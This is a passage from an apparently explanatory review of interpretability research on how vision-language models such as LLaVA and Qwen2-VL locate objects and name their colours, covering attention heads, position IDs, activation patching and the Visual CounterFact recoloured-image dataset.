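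Their results conflict with those of Yu and Ananiadou less than the percentages suggest. Two sets of ten that share eight members have an IoU of 8/12, or 67%, and this is the number to compare with 38%. Yu and Ananiadou also score only the top 1% of heads, and only at the last token, where Nikankin and colleagues also found the most overlap. The two kinds of question may share their strongest heads even if they don't share most of a circuit with thousands of smaller contributors. Finally, the 38% is an average over tasks that differed considerably and three models that do not include LLaVA.

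Together, the two papers support a limited version of the claim. The heads that write the colour word at the last token are partly the same for text and images, but the components that process the image differ from those that process a sentence.

Nikankin and colleagues also tried to make image tokens more similar to text. They found that image tokens come to resemble the corresponding words only in late layers, after other positions have already taken information from them. They copied the late versions back into earlier layers and ran the model again. Accuracy rose by an average of 4.6 percentage points across all tasks and models, but on the colour task it rose by only 0.6 points in Qwen2-VL, 1.5 in Gemma 3 and 4.0 in Pixtral. These gains are from the best of many layer combinations, so the smallest could easily be due to chance. A small gain would make sense if colour can already be decoded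 easily from the early image tokens, as Yu and Ananiadou found in LLaVA.

### Heads that specialise in colour words

Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2025), in *Head Pursuit*, tested heads by changing their outputs. They looked for heads in LLaVA-NeXT-7B that specialise in a group of words, such as colours. For each head, they collected its outputs on many images, averaged over the image tokens, in a matrix $H$ with one row per image. They then tried to rebuild $H$ from the unembedding rows of colour words alone:

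1. They picked the colour word whose row overlapped most with $H$ across all the images.
2. They found the combination of the chosen rows that came closest to $H$.
3. They subtracted this combination from $H$ and repeated the procedure on what was left, typically for 50 rounds.

The head's score is the share of the variation in $H$ that the colour words explain. A single round on a single image would be the logit lens, so the method extends it to many images and several words at once. A head that consistently lowers the logits of colour words could also score well, because the combination can include negative amounts of those words.

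To test the top-scoring heads, they reversed the sign of the heads' outputs while the model wrote captions for photographs. The table gives the number of colour words and a standard measure of caption quality, both as percentages of their normal values.

| Heads reversed | Colour words, selected heads | Colour words, logit-lens heads | Colour words, random heads | Caption quality, selected heads |
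|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 27% | 100% | 109% | 96% |
| 16 | 18% | 76% | 115% | 91% |
| 32 | 14% | 54% | 121% | 80% |

Reversing eight heads, less than 1% of the total, removed almost three quarters of the colour words and barely affected the rest of the caption. With 16 heads reversed, "A small dachshund wearing a pink sweater" became "A small dachshund wearing a sweater". Multiplying the outputs of the same heads by five instead produced "A black and brown dog wearing a pink sweater". Across all the photographs, multiplying the outputs of 32 heads by five raised the number of colour words to 244% of normal, while doing the same to random heads left it at 96%.

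This is stronger causal evidence than Yu and Ananiadou provide, but it concerns a different behaviour. Basile and colleagues counted colour words without checking whether the colours were right. A head that makes the model more likely to mention colours would pass their test even if it carried no information about which colour the dog is. Reversing a head also does more than remove it, because the model receives evidence against the colours it would otherwise have mentioned. Basile and colleagues also selected heads by what the heads write at image tokens, whereas Yu and Ananiadou looked at the last token. One way to connect the two results would be to intervene on the same heads during colour questions and count how often "brown" changes to "white" or to a word that is not a colour.

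Some evidence comes from naming textures, a task with right and wrong answers. Basile and colleagues used the names of the textures to select attention heads, then asked LLaVA-NeXT-7B to name the texture in a photograph. Reversing 16 of the selected heads had little effect, but reversing 32 reduced accuracy to 58% of normal, compared with 96% for random heads. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, accuracy fell to 18% of normal with 32 selected heads reversed and to 53% with 32 random ones. Because reversing random heads can also greatly reduce accuracy, the result for the selected heads means little without this comparison.

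### Comparing with random heads

Basile and colleagues compared each selection with ten random sets that had the same number of heads in each layer as the selection. Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, show why one random set is not enough. They studied another common method for finding visual heads, which ranks heads by how much of their attention falls on the image region that a question is about.

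They made 12 selections of 100 heads each in Qwen3-VL-8B, varying the images, the type of question, and the tokens whose attention they measured. The questions either gave a position (what is happening in the third panel) or named an object ("Find the truck"). Two selections made from separate halves of the same data shared 96 to 99 heads. Selections shared a median of 84 heads when the images changed from comics to photographs, 55 when the type of question changed, and 49 when they measured attention from different tokens. A list of a model's visual heads therefore depends heavily on how researchers select them.

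Kadir and Sonntag then tested each selection in two ways. One was steering, in which they forced the heads to attend to one part of a picture and measured how much more likely the right answer was when that part was the right one rather than a wrong one. No selection did better than random heads from the same layers. The random sets scored anywhere from −0.34 to 0.84, so whether a selection appears to beat random heads can depend on which set it is compared with. Two earlier papers on visual heads each used only one random set. However, the steering was extremely strong, and a pilot experiment suggests that weaker steering may distinguish some selections from random heads.

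To test whether the heads were necessary, they blocked them from attending to the image during multiple-choice questions about what a photograph shows. The selection with the largest effect was based on how much the question tokens attended to a named object. Blocking it lowered the average probability of the right answer from 0.995 to 0.883, while blocking random sets of heads had almost no effect. The four selections based on the last token's attention were no more necessary than random heads, and neither were the 100 heads that attended most to the image overall.

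These results give reason for caution about the attention figures from Yu and Ananiadou, because a head can attend from the last token to exactly the right region even when the model's answer doesn't depend on that head. Their log-probability score improves on attention alone because it also reflects what the head copies. But they did not compare their heads with random ones from the same layers, and Kadir and Sonntag's tests involved naming objects, so it is still unknown whether LLaVA's colour answers depend on head 6 of layer 19.

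### Directly from the image or through the question

According to Yu and Ananiadou, the last token gets "brown" directly from the dog's image patches. Knockout experiments by Zhi Zhang and colleagues suggest that LLaVA-1.5 depends little on this direct connection, because the visual information reaches the last token through the question tokens.

The attention figures suggest that the heads Yu and Ananiadou examined read the colour directly from the image. The 20 patches receive 0.807 of the attention, which leaves at most 0.193 for the question and everything else. If the last token had got the colour mainly from the word "dog" in the question, heads that read from that word should have ranked highest. However, Yu and Ananiadou report what share of the total rise in log probability comes from the colour word only for the text prompts, and give no matching figure for the image. Other heads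 might still bring some of the colour from the question tokens.

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models*, studied questions about the main object in an image. They found that text information reaches the last token, and the tokens that mark roles in the chat format, before image information does. This order fits the idea that the last token needs information about the question before it can attend to the matching patches. The same order could also occur if the image information came through the question tokens, so it doesn't show which route the information takes.

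The strongest evidence for the indirect route comes from Kadir and Sonntag. They took the selection of heads that mattered most and blocked its access to the image at some positions only:

| Positions where the heads could not attend to the image | Effect on the right answer |
|---|---|
| All positions | 0.126 |
| Question and answer options | 0.140 |
| Last token | 0.000 |

The effect is the fall in the right answer's probability, minus the fall in a control condition with an unrelated photograph. Almost all of this effect came from the question and the answer options. Blocking the last token had no effect, even for heads that the researchers had selected for attending from that token to the right region.

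Kadir and Sonntag measured which connections the model needs, while Yu and Ananiadou measured which ones contribute in a normal run. These two sets of connections can differ, as Salazar and colleagues found when studying how Qwen3-VL-4B names objects.

The format of the question may explain much of the remaining disagreement. Kadir and Sonntag used multiple-choice questions, and much of the knockout evidence also comes from questions that offer a choice. The model can match the options to the image before it reaches the last token, but an open colour question has no options to match. Yu and Ananiadou asked the model to name colours in open questions, and Salazar and colleagues asked it to name objects. Both experiments, the only two of this kind, suggest that the last token reads the image directly. So for an open colour question, the last token most likely reads the colour from the dog's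 patches, though the question tokens may hold a copy that it can use instead.

Activation patching could test this account in LLaVA. The researcher would run the model on the brown dog but let the last token read image tokens from a run with a white dog, while the question tokens kept their states from the brown-dog run. If the answer changed to "white", the last token would be getting the colour from the image tokens. If it stayed "brown", the last token would be getting the colour from the question tokens. Repeating the test with only the highest-scoring heads, and then with random heads from the same layers, would show whether the highest-scoring heads in particular fetch the colour.

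## Choosing the right object when several are in view

An image of a red square and a blue circle contains the same colours and shapes as an image of a blue square and a red circle. A model that recorded only which features were present could not tell the two images apart. Cognitive scientists call the problem of keeping track of which features belong to which object the binding problem. Answering "white" when asked about the brown dog would be a binding error.

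Separate image tokens solve part of the problem, because the tokens on the dog can hold both "dog" and "brown", but the model still has to read from the right tokens. Attention heads might match the animal in the question with the animal in each patch, as Yu and Ananiadou proposed, but this can't explain every case. For example, a model might have to complete the sentence "This image contains a red square and a" for an image of a red square and a blue circle. The prompt contains no feature of the circle for a head to match, so the model needs some other way to refer to it.

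### Binding IDs in text and images

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed a mechanism for text-only models. Suppose a text reads "The green object contains item P. The red object contains item I." According to their account, the model adds a label, or binding ID, to the vectors of words that belong together. For the $k$-th pair, with object $O_k$ and item $I_k$,

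$$Z_{O_k} = f_O(O_k) + b_O(k), \qquad Z_{I_k} = f_I(I_k) + b_I(k)$$

Here $Z$ is the internal vector, $f$ is the part that represents the content, and $b$ is the binding part, which depends only on $k$. When asked what the green object contains, the model selects the item with the same $k$ as that object. If this is right, swapping the binding parts of the two objects should make the model answer that the green object contains item I.

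*Investigating Mechanisms for In-Context Vision Language Binding* (Saravanan, Tapaswi and Gandhi, 2025) tested how LLaVA-OneVision-7B connects objects in an image with text about them. Each image showed two 3D objects, such as a green sphere and a red cube. The text identified each object by colour and said which item it contained, for example that the green object contained item P. The question identified the object by shape, as in "What does the sphere contain?" To answer, the model had to connect the sphere's image patches with the words "green object" and then with item P.

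They estimated the difference between the two binding vectors by averaging the difference between activations over many pairs of examples. Then they added this estimate to one object's activations and subtracted it from the other's. The table gives the share of examples in which the original item still ranked highest.

| Activations edited | First object | Second object |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 |
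| Image tokens of the objects | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| Words for the items | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Both of these | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Colour words | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Editing either the objects or the items made the model swap the pairings, and editing both made the labels match again. Using random vectors of the same length had no effect.

Saravanan and colleagues conclude that an object's image tokens share a binding ID with the text that refers to it. However, in a model that places the image first, the image tokens can't depend on how the text later pairs objects with items, so the vector that distinguishes the two objects must come from the image alone. The objects appeared at fixed places, so this vector may just encode where each object is. Answers stayed the same when the researchers exchanged the objects' token positions, but this doesn't rule out location. LLaVA-OneVision uses rotary position embedding,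 which applies token positions only when the model computes attention scores, so exchanging them doesn't remove any location information that the vision encoder has already written into the vectors.

### Position IDs

Assouel, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Symbolic Mechanisms*, argue that VLMs do use location as the label. They call the code for an object's place a position ID. It works like an address: it identifies an object without describing it. Their main task was to complete a description that leaves out one object, like the sentence about the red square above. They propose that three groups of attention heads do this in order:

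1. ID retrieval heads operate at the words that describe an object in the prompt. They match "red square" with the image and bring the square's position ID to those words.
2. ID selection heads operate at the last token. They use the IDs of the objects already described to determine the ID of the object that comes next.
3. Feature retrieval heads also operate at the last token. They use the selected ID as a query, attend to the patches with the matching ID, and copy the object's colour and shape.

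Assouel and colleagues first checked whether the expected information appears in this order in Qwen2-VL, which has 28 layers. They measured how similar the model's internal vectors were for every pair of examples, and compared this with how close the two target objects were to each other and how many features they shared. At the words describing an object, similarity followed location most closely in layers 14 to 17. At the last token, it followed location most closely in layers 18 to 21 and colour and shape in layers 23 to 26. So the model represents where the missing object is before it represents what the object looks like.

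### Separating location from colour

To find heads that use this information, the researchers patched the output of one head at a time. An earlier version of *Visual symbolic mechanisms* (Assouel, Campbell and Webb, 2025) describes two conditions that distinguish heads carrying a location from heads carrying a colour. Suppose the original image has an orange triangle on the left and a purple one on the right, and the prompt is "This is an image with an orange triangle and a", so the correct next word is "purple".

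| Second image | Patching a head that carries a location | Patching a head that carries a colour |
|---|---|---|
| The triangles change places | the answer moves towards "orange" | the answer stays "purple" |
| A pink triangle replaces the purple one | the answer stays "purple" | the answer moves towards "pink" |

In the first condition, the purple triangle is on the left in the second image, so a location head outputs the code for "left". When the researcher copies this output into the original run, later heads attend to the left and retrieve orange. A colour head outputs "purple" for both images, so patching it changes nothing. In the second condition, the target stays on the right but its colour changes, so only the colour head's output differs.

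Each head's score is the change in the logit difference between the predicted answer and the original one. If the logit of "orange" is 4 below that of "purple" before patching and 2 above it afterwards, the score is 6.

In Qwen2-VL-7B, with scores averaged over 50 examples, the heads identified by the first condition were mainly in layers 18 to 21. Assouel and colleagues called these position ID heads. The second condition identified feature retrieval heads, mainly in layers 21 to 27. The five highest-scoring position ID heads attended mostly to the words for the object that the prompt had just described, while the top feature retrieval heads attended mostly to the patches of the target.

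The final version calls the position ID heads "ID selection heads" and places them mainly in layers 18 and 19, with the feature retrieval heads in layers 20 to 27. It places the ID retrieval heads in layers 12 to 16, based on a third condition that patches the words describing the first object. Individual ID retrieval heads have small effects. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the highest scores are about 0.2 for ID retrieval, 0.5 for ID selection and 2 for feature retrieval. Many heads probably contribute to retrieving IDs, which makes it harder to tell exactly which ones belong to the group.

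Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models*, found the same sequence with a different task. They showed Qwen2-VL-7B three coloured squares in a row and asked for the colour of the square to the left or right of another. They then replaced the whole residual stream at the last token with the one from a second run, which had different colours and asked about the opposite direction. Replacing it at any layer up to 19 did not change the answer. At layers 20 to 22, the replacement made the model name the colour in the original image at the position the second run asked about. From layer 23, the model named the colour at that position in the second image. The last token therefore holds a position first and a colour in later layers. The other four models they tested behaved similarly.

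### Swapping the keys

If feature retrieval heads find an object by its position ID, the keys of that object's patches should contain the ID. Assouel and colleagues tested this in Qwen2-VL-7B with the prompt "In this image, the color of the [shape] is". Each image had four objects in a two-by-two grid. The objects all differed in shape and colour, and each covered four patches.

For two places $A$ and $B$, they computed the average difference between the keys at layer $l$:

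$$D_{A \to B}^{l} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[x_B^l - x_A^l\right]$$

where $x_A^l$ is the mean key of the four patches at place $A$ in image $x$. Averaging over many images removes most of what is specific to a colour or shape and leaves the difference between the places. They then exchanged the two location codes:

$$K_{A'}^l = K_A^l + D_{A \to B}^l, \qquad K_{B'}^l = K_B^l - D_{A \to B}^l$$

Suppose an image has a red circle at the top left and a blue square at the bottom right, and the question is about the circle's colour. The model retrieves the circle's position ID, "top left", and the last token attends to patches with that ID. After the swap, the blue square's patches have the "top left" ID in their keys, but their value vectors, which determine what an attention head copies, still encode blue. The model should therefore answer "blue".

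When the researchers swapped the keys in layers 21 to 28, the model named the other object's colour in 93% to 99% of cases, depending on the pair of places. The swap was much less effective when made only in the layers before 21. It was also much less effective when made in all layers at once, even though that includes layers 21 to 28, so changing the earlier keys must disrupt something else that the answer depends on.

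In a related experiment on the first step, the researchers swapped the position IDs in the patches' value vectors in layers 5 to 15, where location information passes to the words of the prompt. This also significantly affected the colour that the model named.

Together, these results suggest that the model might answer "What is the color of the dog?" in two steps. At the word "dog", it finds the dog's patches by their content and retrieves their location. It then passes this location to the last token, where it is used to fetch "brown". This differs from Yu and Ananiadou's account, in which the final heads match on the animal itself. Changing the location part of the keys redirected the heads in Qwen2-VL, which would not have happened if they had matched mainly on shape. The drop in attention that Yu and Ananiadou measured when the animal was missing from the photograph fits either account,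 because the model would have had no location to retrieve.

The key swap also supports the view that, for open colour questions, the model reads colour directly from the object's patches in late layers. If the question tokens had already contained the colour by layer 20 and the last token had got it from them, changing the keys of the image patches after that layer should have had little effect.

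### Other models and more realistic images

The first version tested only Qwen2-VL-7B. For the final version, Assouel and colleagues looked for the three groups of heads in seven models: Qwen2-VL, three sizes of Qwen2.5-VL from 3B to 32B, both sizes of LLaVA-1.5, and LLaVA-OneVision-7B. They repeated the key swap on six of these models and found it highly effective in all six. They swapped the keys before the model applied its rotary position embedding, so the code they exchanged is separate from that embedding. The swap was also twice as strong as an exact exchange, so it is a slightly weaker test of what the model does normally.

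They then used computer-generated scenes with realistic lighting and backgrounds. Each of the 200 images showed two animals in different colours, chosen from camels, dolphins and elephants in green, red or white. The prompt described one animal, as in "There is a red dolphin and a", and the researchers changed the ID for "right" into the ID for "left" or the reverse:

$$\tilde{o}_h(x) = o_h(x) + \alpha\,(d_t - d_o)$$

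Here $o_h(x)$ is the output of head $h$, $d_o$ and $d_t$ are its average outputs for the original and the new ID, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. For feature retrieval heads, the researchers edited the queries instead of the outputs. The edit redirected the model to the intended animal in more than 79% of cases for every group of heads in every model. That figure is for the best of many combinations of $\alpha$ and number of heads. The researchers did not make the same edits to random heads from the same layers, so the result is stronger evidence for position IDs than for this particular choice of heads.

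Real photographs are harder to test because nobody knows in advance which ID the model gives to which object. Assouel and colleagues asked models to list the objects in COCO photographs and used the order of the list in place of known IDs. From one set of photographs, they computed the average output of the ID selection heads when the model was about to name the first object. They then gave the model other photographs and inserted this average when it was about to name the second object. They predicted that the model would repeat the first object, and report that the intervention worked in LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL. Since the first object is in a different place in each photograph, the average probably represents "first in the list" more than any fixed location.

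Other results suggest that a position ID is more than a pair of coordinates. The researchers moved a two-by-two group of objects around a three-by-three grid, so that the central square held the group's bottom-right object in one placement and its top-left object in another. In the Qwen models, the last token's vector for the central object depended much more on the object's place within the group than on its place in the image. The difference was smaller in the LLaVA models. The 2025 version adds that Qwen2-VL-7B always listed the four objects of a regular grid in reading order. This tendency was weaker with irregular arrangements.

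### Why shared features cause errors

Binding errors are more common when objects share features. Assouel and colleagues used three-by-three grids of objects. In some grids, all nine objects had different colours and different shapes. In others, the objects combined three colours with three shapes in every possible way, so a red square would share its colour with two other objects and its shape with two more.

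A calculation illustrates why this could be a problem for ID retrieval. Suppose each feature that matches the words "red square" adds 2 to a patch's attention score. If no other object is red or square, the red square scores 4 and the other eight objects score 0, so the softmax gives the red square $e^4/(e^4+8)$, or 87% of the attention. If four of the other objects are either red or square, but not both, the red square receives only $e^4/(e^4+4e^2+4)$, or 62%. The location that reaches the words is then a mixture, with 38% of the weight coming from other objects.

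Consistent with this, vectors at both the prompt words and the last token represented location less accurately when objects in the image shared features. In *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026) examined attention in Qwen2.5-VL-7B as it searched for a target, such as a green T among green Ls and red Ts. Attention went mainly to distractors that shared a feature with the target, and much less to those that shared none.

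Haputhanthri and colleagues also compared the similarities between the model's vectors for single coloured letters with two idealised patterns. If the model has separate codes for colour and shape, a green T should partly resemble a red T. If it has a distinct code for every combination, a green T should resemble a red T no more than it resembles any other object. The measured similarities correlated at 0.93 with the first pattern and 0.63 with the second. Separate codes allow a model to represent combinations it has never encountered, but they also produce partial matches. The researchers conclude that these partial matches cause binding errors. Their attention analysis doesn't prove this, because they did not remove the attention to similar distractors and check whether the errors disappeared.

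### Repairing binding errors

Assouel and colleagues tried to repair the errors by supplying cleaner position IDs. For each place in the grid, they averaged the outputs of the ID selection heads over successful examples with distinct features. They then inserted these averages when the model processed images with shared features. The last column shows what share of the accuracy gap between the two kinds of image this closed.

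| Model | Distinct features | Shared features | Shared features, repaired | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 70.3% | 27.5% | 32.1% | 11% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 75.0% | 41.2% | 51.6% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 91.2% | 69.0% | 80.1% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 89.9% | 51.2% | 62.3% | 29% |

The 2025 version obtained a similar result by replacing the entire last-token vector at layer 18 of Qwen2-VL-7B. When objects shared features, accuracy fell from 99% to 89% on three-by-three grids and from 79% to 59% on four-by-four grids. The replacement raised it to 94% and 70%, respectively.

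The researchers interpret these gains as evidence that faulty position IDs cause binding errors, which is probably true of some errors. But the intervention always inserted the average for the correct object's place, which gave the model the answer's location. Even so, most of the gap remained in three of the four models in the table. Either the averages were poor substitutes for real position IDs, or many errors arise later, when the feature retrieval heads read from the image.

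Training can make larger differences. Molmo-7B learned to "point" at objects by writing their coordinates one after another. Haputhanthri and colleagues found that the model's attention moves from object to object as it writes them, although its training never specified where it should attend. Attention matched the written coordinates most closely in layer 19. When they replaced that layer's attention pattern for one object with its pattern for another, the model became more likely to write the second object's coordinates.

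They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 2,000 search images, each with 50 letters and at most one target. One version learned to answer immediately, while the other learned to first point to the objects and name the colour and shape of each. Both were nearly perfect on images with one target, but only the pointing version still worked on images with more targets, even though extra targets should have made the task easier. After this training, the model attended more to the target and less to the distractors.

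Haputhanthri and colleagues describe this as eliminating binding errors. As they acknowledge, though, the direct version's failure looks more like a shortcut, in which it learned some regularity of images with a single target instead of learning to search. The pointing version also wrote down every object's features, so it could take its answer from its own text. Pointing may well reduce binding errors, but this comparison doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from attending to one object at a time.

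### Where the location information comes from

Assouel and colleagues show that models use position IDs, but not which part of the model creates them. Cui and colleagues trained linear probes on image tokens immediately after the projector to predict whether an object was first, second or third in a row or column. The probes were almost perfectly accurate, so the vision encoder already provides this information. The probes also classified background tokens consistently. When objects were in a row, they labelled the background above and below the left object "first", so their predictions formed vertical strips across the image.

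To test whether the language model uses the strips, the researchers swapped the location information of the left and right squares while keeping the colours in place, by copying in tokens from a second image in which the two colours had changed sides. When they replaced only the tokens on the squares, the answer did not reliably change. When they also replaced the background strips, the model named the colour on the wrong side, even if they made the replacement before the language model's first layer. However, the strips are a coarse unit, since each was four tokens wide in Qwen2-VL-7B and the two together covered two thirds of the image's width.

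The language model can also produce location information itself. Cui and colleagues removed the encoder's contribution by giving each square the tokens of a same-coloured square that was alone in the middle of an image, and by taking the background tokens from an empty image. Accuracy dropped substantially but stayed above the 33.3% expected by chance. Under these conditions, replacing only the squares' tokens in layers 11 to 20 did change the answer. The researchers conclude that the encoder is the main source of location information and the language model is a backup.

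This seems to conflict with the key swap, where editing only the object's patches was enough, but differences between the interventions may explain it. Cui and colleagues replaced vectors at one layer, so in later layers the squares' tokens could regain the original location from the surrounding background. The key swap changed the keys directly in every layer where the feature retrieval heads operate, so later layers could not undo it. If this explains the conflict, the heads read an object's location from its own patches, but the background helps maintain it there. Running the key swap in a single layer, with and without the background, would test this.

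### Location on the words of the question

Kang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models*, looked for location in the text. They placed 3D objects on a four-by-four grid over natural backgrounds and recorded the vector of the object's name in a question such as "Is there an [object]?". For each object $o$ at place $(i,j)$, they subtracted the object's average over all places, then averaged the result over $N$ objects:

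$$\Delta_L(i,j) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left[\phi_L(o_n; i,j) - \bar{\phi}_L(o_n)\right]$$

Here $\phi_L$ is the name's vector at layer $L$. The result, which they call a spatial ID, should contain the object's location but not its identity. In middle layers, the spatial IDs themselves form an approximate grid.

The researchers then asked 11 models whether one object in a COCO photograph was to the left or right of another, and added spatial IDs that pointed to the wrong answer. In the median model, this reversed the preference between the two answers in about 64% of cases, compared with 29.5% for random vectors of the same length. Given the rate for random vectors, some of the reversals must come from disturbing the model, but the spatial IDs clearly had their own effect.

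This agrees with the first step in the account of Assouel and colleagues, where the model adds an object's location to the words for it in the middle layers. The papers differ on what happens next. Kang and colleagues found that replacing the image tokens had no effect after the middle layers, and they conclude that the model continues its reasoning in the text tokens. But the key swap only works if the model still reads the image in late layers. Both can be true, because the model needs only the locations to answer a question about left and right, and it has already added those to the words by then. For a question about colour, it has to use the location to get the colour from the image. Kang and colleagues did change the colours in an image instead of mirroring it, but as a control for their left-right questions, so their results don't show where a colour answer comes from.

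### How much depends on coloured shapes

| Work | Where the label or location is | Main images | Tests on photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saravanan and colleagues | object patches and words | two 3D shapes | none |
| Assouel and colleagues | object patches, prompt words, last token | coloured shapes; generated animals | order of listing objects |
| Cui and colleagues | strips of image tokens, last token | squares, shapes and object pictures | spatial relations |
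| Kang and colleagues | words for objects | 3D objects on natural backgrounds | spatial relations |
| Haputhanthri and colleagues | attention while pointing | coloured letters and shapes | counting |

Hasani and colleagues (2025) use the related term "Grounding IDs" in a paper on how external cues shape binding between images and text. These terms may not all refer to the same code. Spatial IDs and position IDs both represent location, and the binding vectors on image patches could too. But the ID for "first in the list" in COCO photographs seems to represent order, and binding IDs in text don't need a visual location.

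Evidence that a model uses an object's location to fetch its colour comes almost entirely from artificial images. The most direct test, the key swap, used only coloured shapes. Such images may favour a location code, because the researchers shuffled shapes and colours between places and many of the objects looked alike. A dog and a cat in a photograph differ in many ways besides location, so a model might be able to pick the right one by matching the content of their patches alone.

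The generated scenes with two coloured animals are the most similar to the scene with the cat and the dog. Changing the position ID redirected the models from one animal to the other, even with animals as different as a dolphin and an elephant. Location can therefore override content when the researchers make the signal strong enough. It is less certain that models normally rely on location when the animals are so easy to tell apart, because the researchers chose the strength that worked best.

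## When the picture contradicts the remembered colour

A model that finds the right object can still name the wrong colour if it answers from memory. In ordinary photographs, the visible and remembered colours usually agree, so a correct answer doesn't show which one the model used. Recolouring the object makes them differ. For a blue strawberry, the visual answer, supported by the image, is "blue", and the prior answer, supported by memorised knowledge, is "red".

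### How to make a blue strawberry

Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025), in *Pixels Versus Priors*, introduced Visual CounterFact, a dataset of such images that several later studies also use. They made the colour images in four steps:

1. They collected objects with a typical colour. In an existing survey, people had listed the attributes of everyday things, and the researchers took the 190 objects for which at least 30% of participants mentioned a particular colour. They then added categories from two large image collections, with typical colours estimated by GPT-4o, for a total of 622 objects.
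2. They searched the web for photographs of each object on a white background, had GPT-4o score three candidates, and kept the best one. This left 575 objects, of which 218 are animals.
3. They asked LLaVA-NeXT "What color is a strawberry?" and randomly chose one of the five common colours it ranked as least likely. They avoided colours close to the original, such as orange for a red object.
4. They isolated the object with a segmentation tool and changed its hue but not its saturation or brightness, which preserves texture and shading. Changing the hue does little to black or grey objects, so they wrote separate rules for those.

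The result is 575 pairs of an ordinary image and a recoloured one. In later studies, Nooralahzadeh and colleagues use 493 pairs, and Lietzow and colleagues use 469.

The *Visual Counterfact* dataset page lists several usual colours for many objects, such as red, green and yellow for apples, so an object doesn't always have a single remembered colour. The recoloured objects come in only eight colours: blue, brown, green, orange, pink, purple, red and yellow. None is black, white or grey, the usual colours of many of the animals. An intervention could therefore raise a model's accuracy on the recoloured images simply by making it favour vivid colours.

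### "This strawberry" and "most strawberries"

Golovanevsky and colleagues asked two questions for each image, one about the visible colour ("What color is this strawberry?") and one about the remembered colour ("What color are most strawberries?"). The table gives the accuracy of three models.

| Model | "This", ordinary image | "This", recoloured image | "Most", ordinary image | "Most", recoloured image |
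|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 82.1% | 81.7% | 84.2% | 37.9% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 85.2% | 83.7% | 87.1% | 47.5% |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 86.8% | 82.6% | 84.5% | 43.3% |

Recolouring the object reduced accuracy by at most about 4 percentage points on "this" questions, but by 40 to 46 points on "most" questions. On "most" questions, the models often named the colour in the picture even though the question was about strawberries in general.

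Lietzow and colleagues found the same sharp drop in accuracy with the question "What color is a strawberry usually?". On recoloured images, accuracy ranged from 17.7% in Qwen2.5-VL-3B to 55.7% in the 7B version of the same model. PaliGemma also improved with size, from 32.4% at 3B to 44.6% at 10B. LLaVA-NeXT scored 21.7%, compared with 37.9% on the "most" question. The wording may matter, but the two studies also used different subsets of the images.

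The more common mistake with colour is to give the colour in the picture when the question asks for the object's usual colour. Models much less often make the opposite mistake, such as answering "yellow" when asked the colour of a blue banana in the picture. Golovanevsky and colleagues report that when models get the pictured colour wrong, they typically confuse similar hues, such as gold and orange, and that they make nearly as many of these errors on ordinary images.

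On other kinds of question, VLMs can answer from prior knowledge even when the image contradicts it. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen3-VL-8B on edited images from five domains, none of which was about colour as such. GPT-5 gave the answer that prior knowledge suggested on between 14.5% and 84.5% of the images, depending on the domain. The results on recoloured fruit therefore don't establish that VLMs generally follow the image over prior knowledge.

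### How the two answers compete across the layers

Golovanevsky and colleagues applied the logit lens to the last token at every layer to trace how a model arrives at one answer or the other. When they showed LLaVA-NeXT a recoloured strawberry and asked what colour most strawberries are, the probability of the prior answer rose in the middle and later layers, but the visual answer often overtook it near the end. When they asked what colour this strawberry is, the visual answer led by the middle layers and usually stayed ahead, although the probability of the prior answer still rose slightly in later layers.

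During the "most" questions with recoloured images, the lead changed at least once on 58% of the images in LLaVA-NeXT, 25% in Qwen2-VL and 11% in Janus-Pro. In LLaVA-NeXT, the images with a change averaged 1.24 switches to the visual answer and 0.79 switches back.

Golovanevsky and colleagues conclude that models start from memorised knowledge and later override it with visual evidence. This describes LLaVA-NeXT better than the other two models. Janus-Pro gave an answer other than the usual colour on more than half of these images, but the leading answer changed on only 11%, so the visual answer was probably ahead from the start in many cases.

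Activation patching seems to give the reverse order. Lietzow and colleagues ran both questions on the same recoloured image and swapped the last token's residual stream between the two runs. From a certain layer onwards, copying the state from the "this" run into the "usually" run changed most answers to the visible colour. The opposite swap became equally effective 3 layers later in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 19 layers later in LLaVA-NeXT. The researchers infer that visual information appears first and that prior knowledge needs additional computation.

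The two methods measure different things, so both results can be correct. The logit lens shows which colour word is easier to read from the last token at a given layer. The swapped vector also carries information about what the question asks for, and it can affect the answer before it favours any colour word. After a swap, the later layers still use the image and question from the run that received the vector. If those layers add the visible colour again, a swap towards the remembered colour can succeed only in layers after that point, even if the remembered colour was available much earlier. The delay is therefore better evidence that later layers readily supply the visible colour than that the remembered colour becomes available late.

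### Steering towards the picture or towards memory

A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's internal vectors to push its answers one way. Golovanevsky and colleagues computed one for each layer $l$ from the two questions:

$$S^l = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D}\left(h_{i,\text{this}}^{l} - h_{i,\text{most}}^{l}\right)$$

Here $D$ is the number of recoloured images, and $h_{i,\text{this}}^l$ and $h_{i,\text{most}}^l$ are the last token's vectors for image $i$ with each question. The image is the same in both runs, so the difference reflects only the change of question. In a new run, the researchers added $S^l$ to the last token's vector in several neighbouring layers to favour the picture, or subtracted it to favour memory.

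In the published version of their paper, Golovanevsky and colleagues report that steering changed an average of 99.3% of colour answers from the remembered colour to the visible one. They tested it only on inputs where the unsteered model had not given the intended answer, so the starting rate was 0%.

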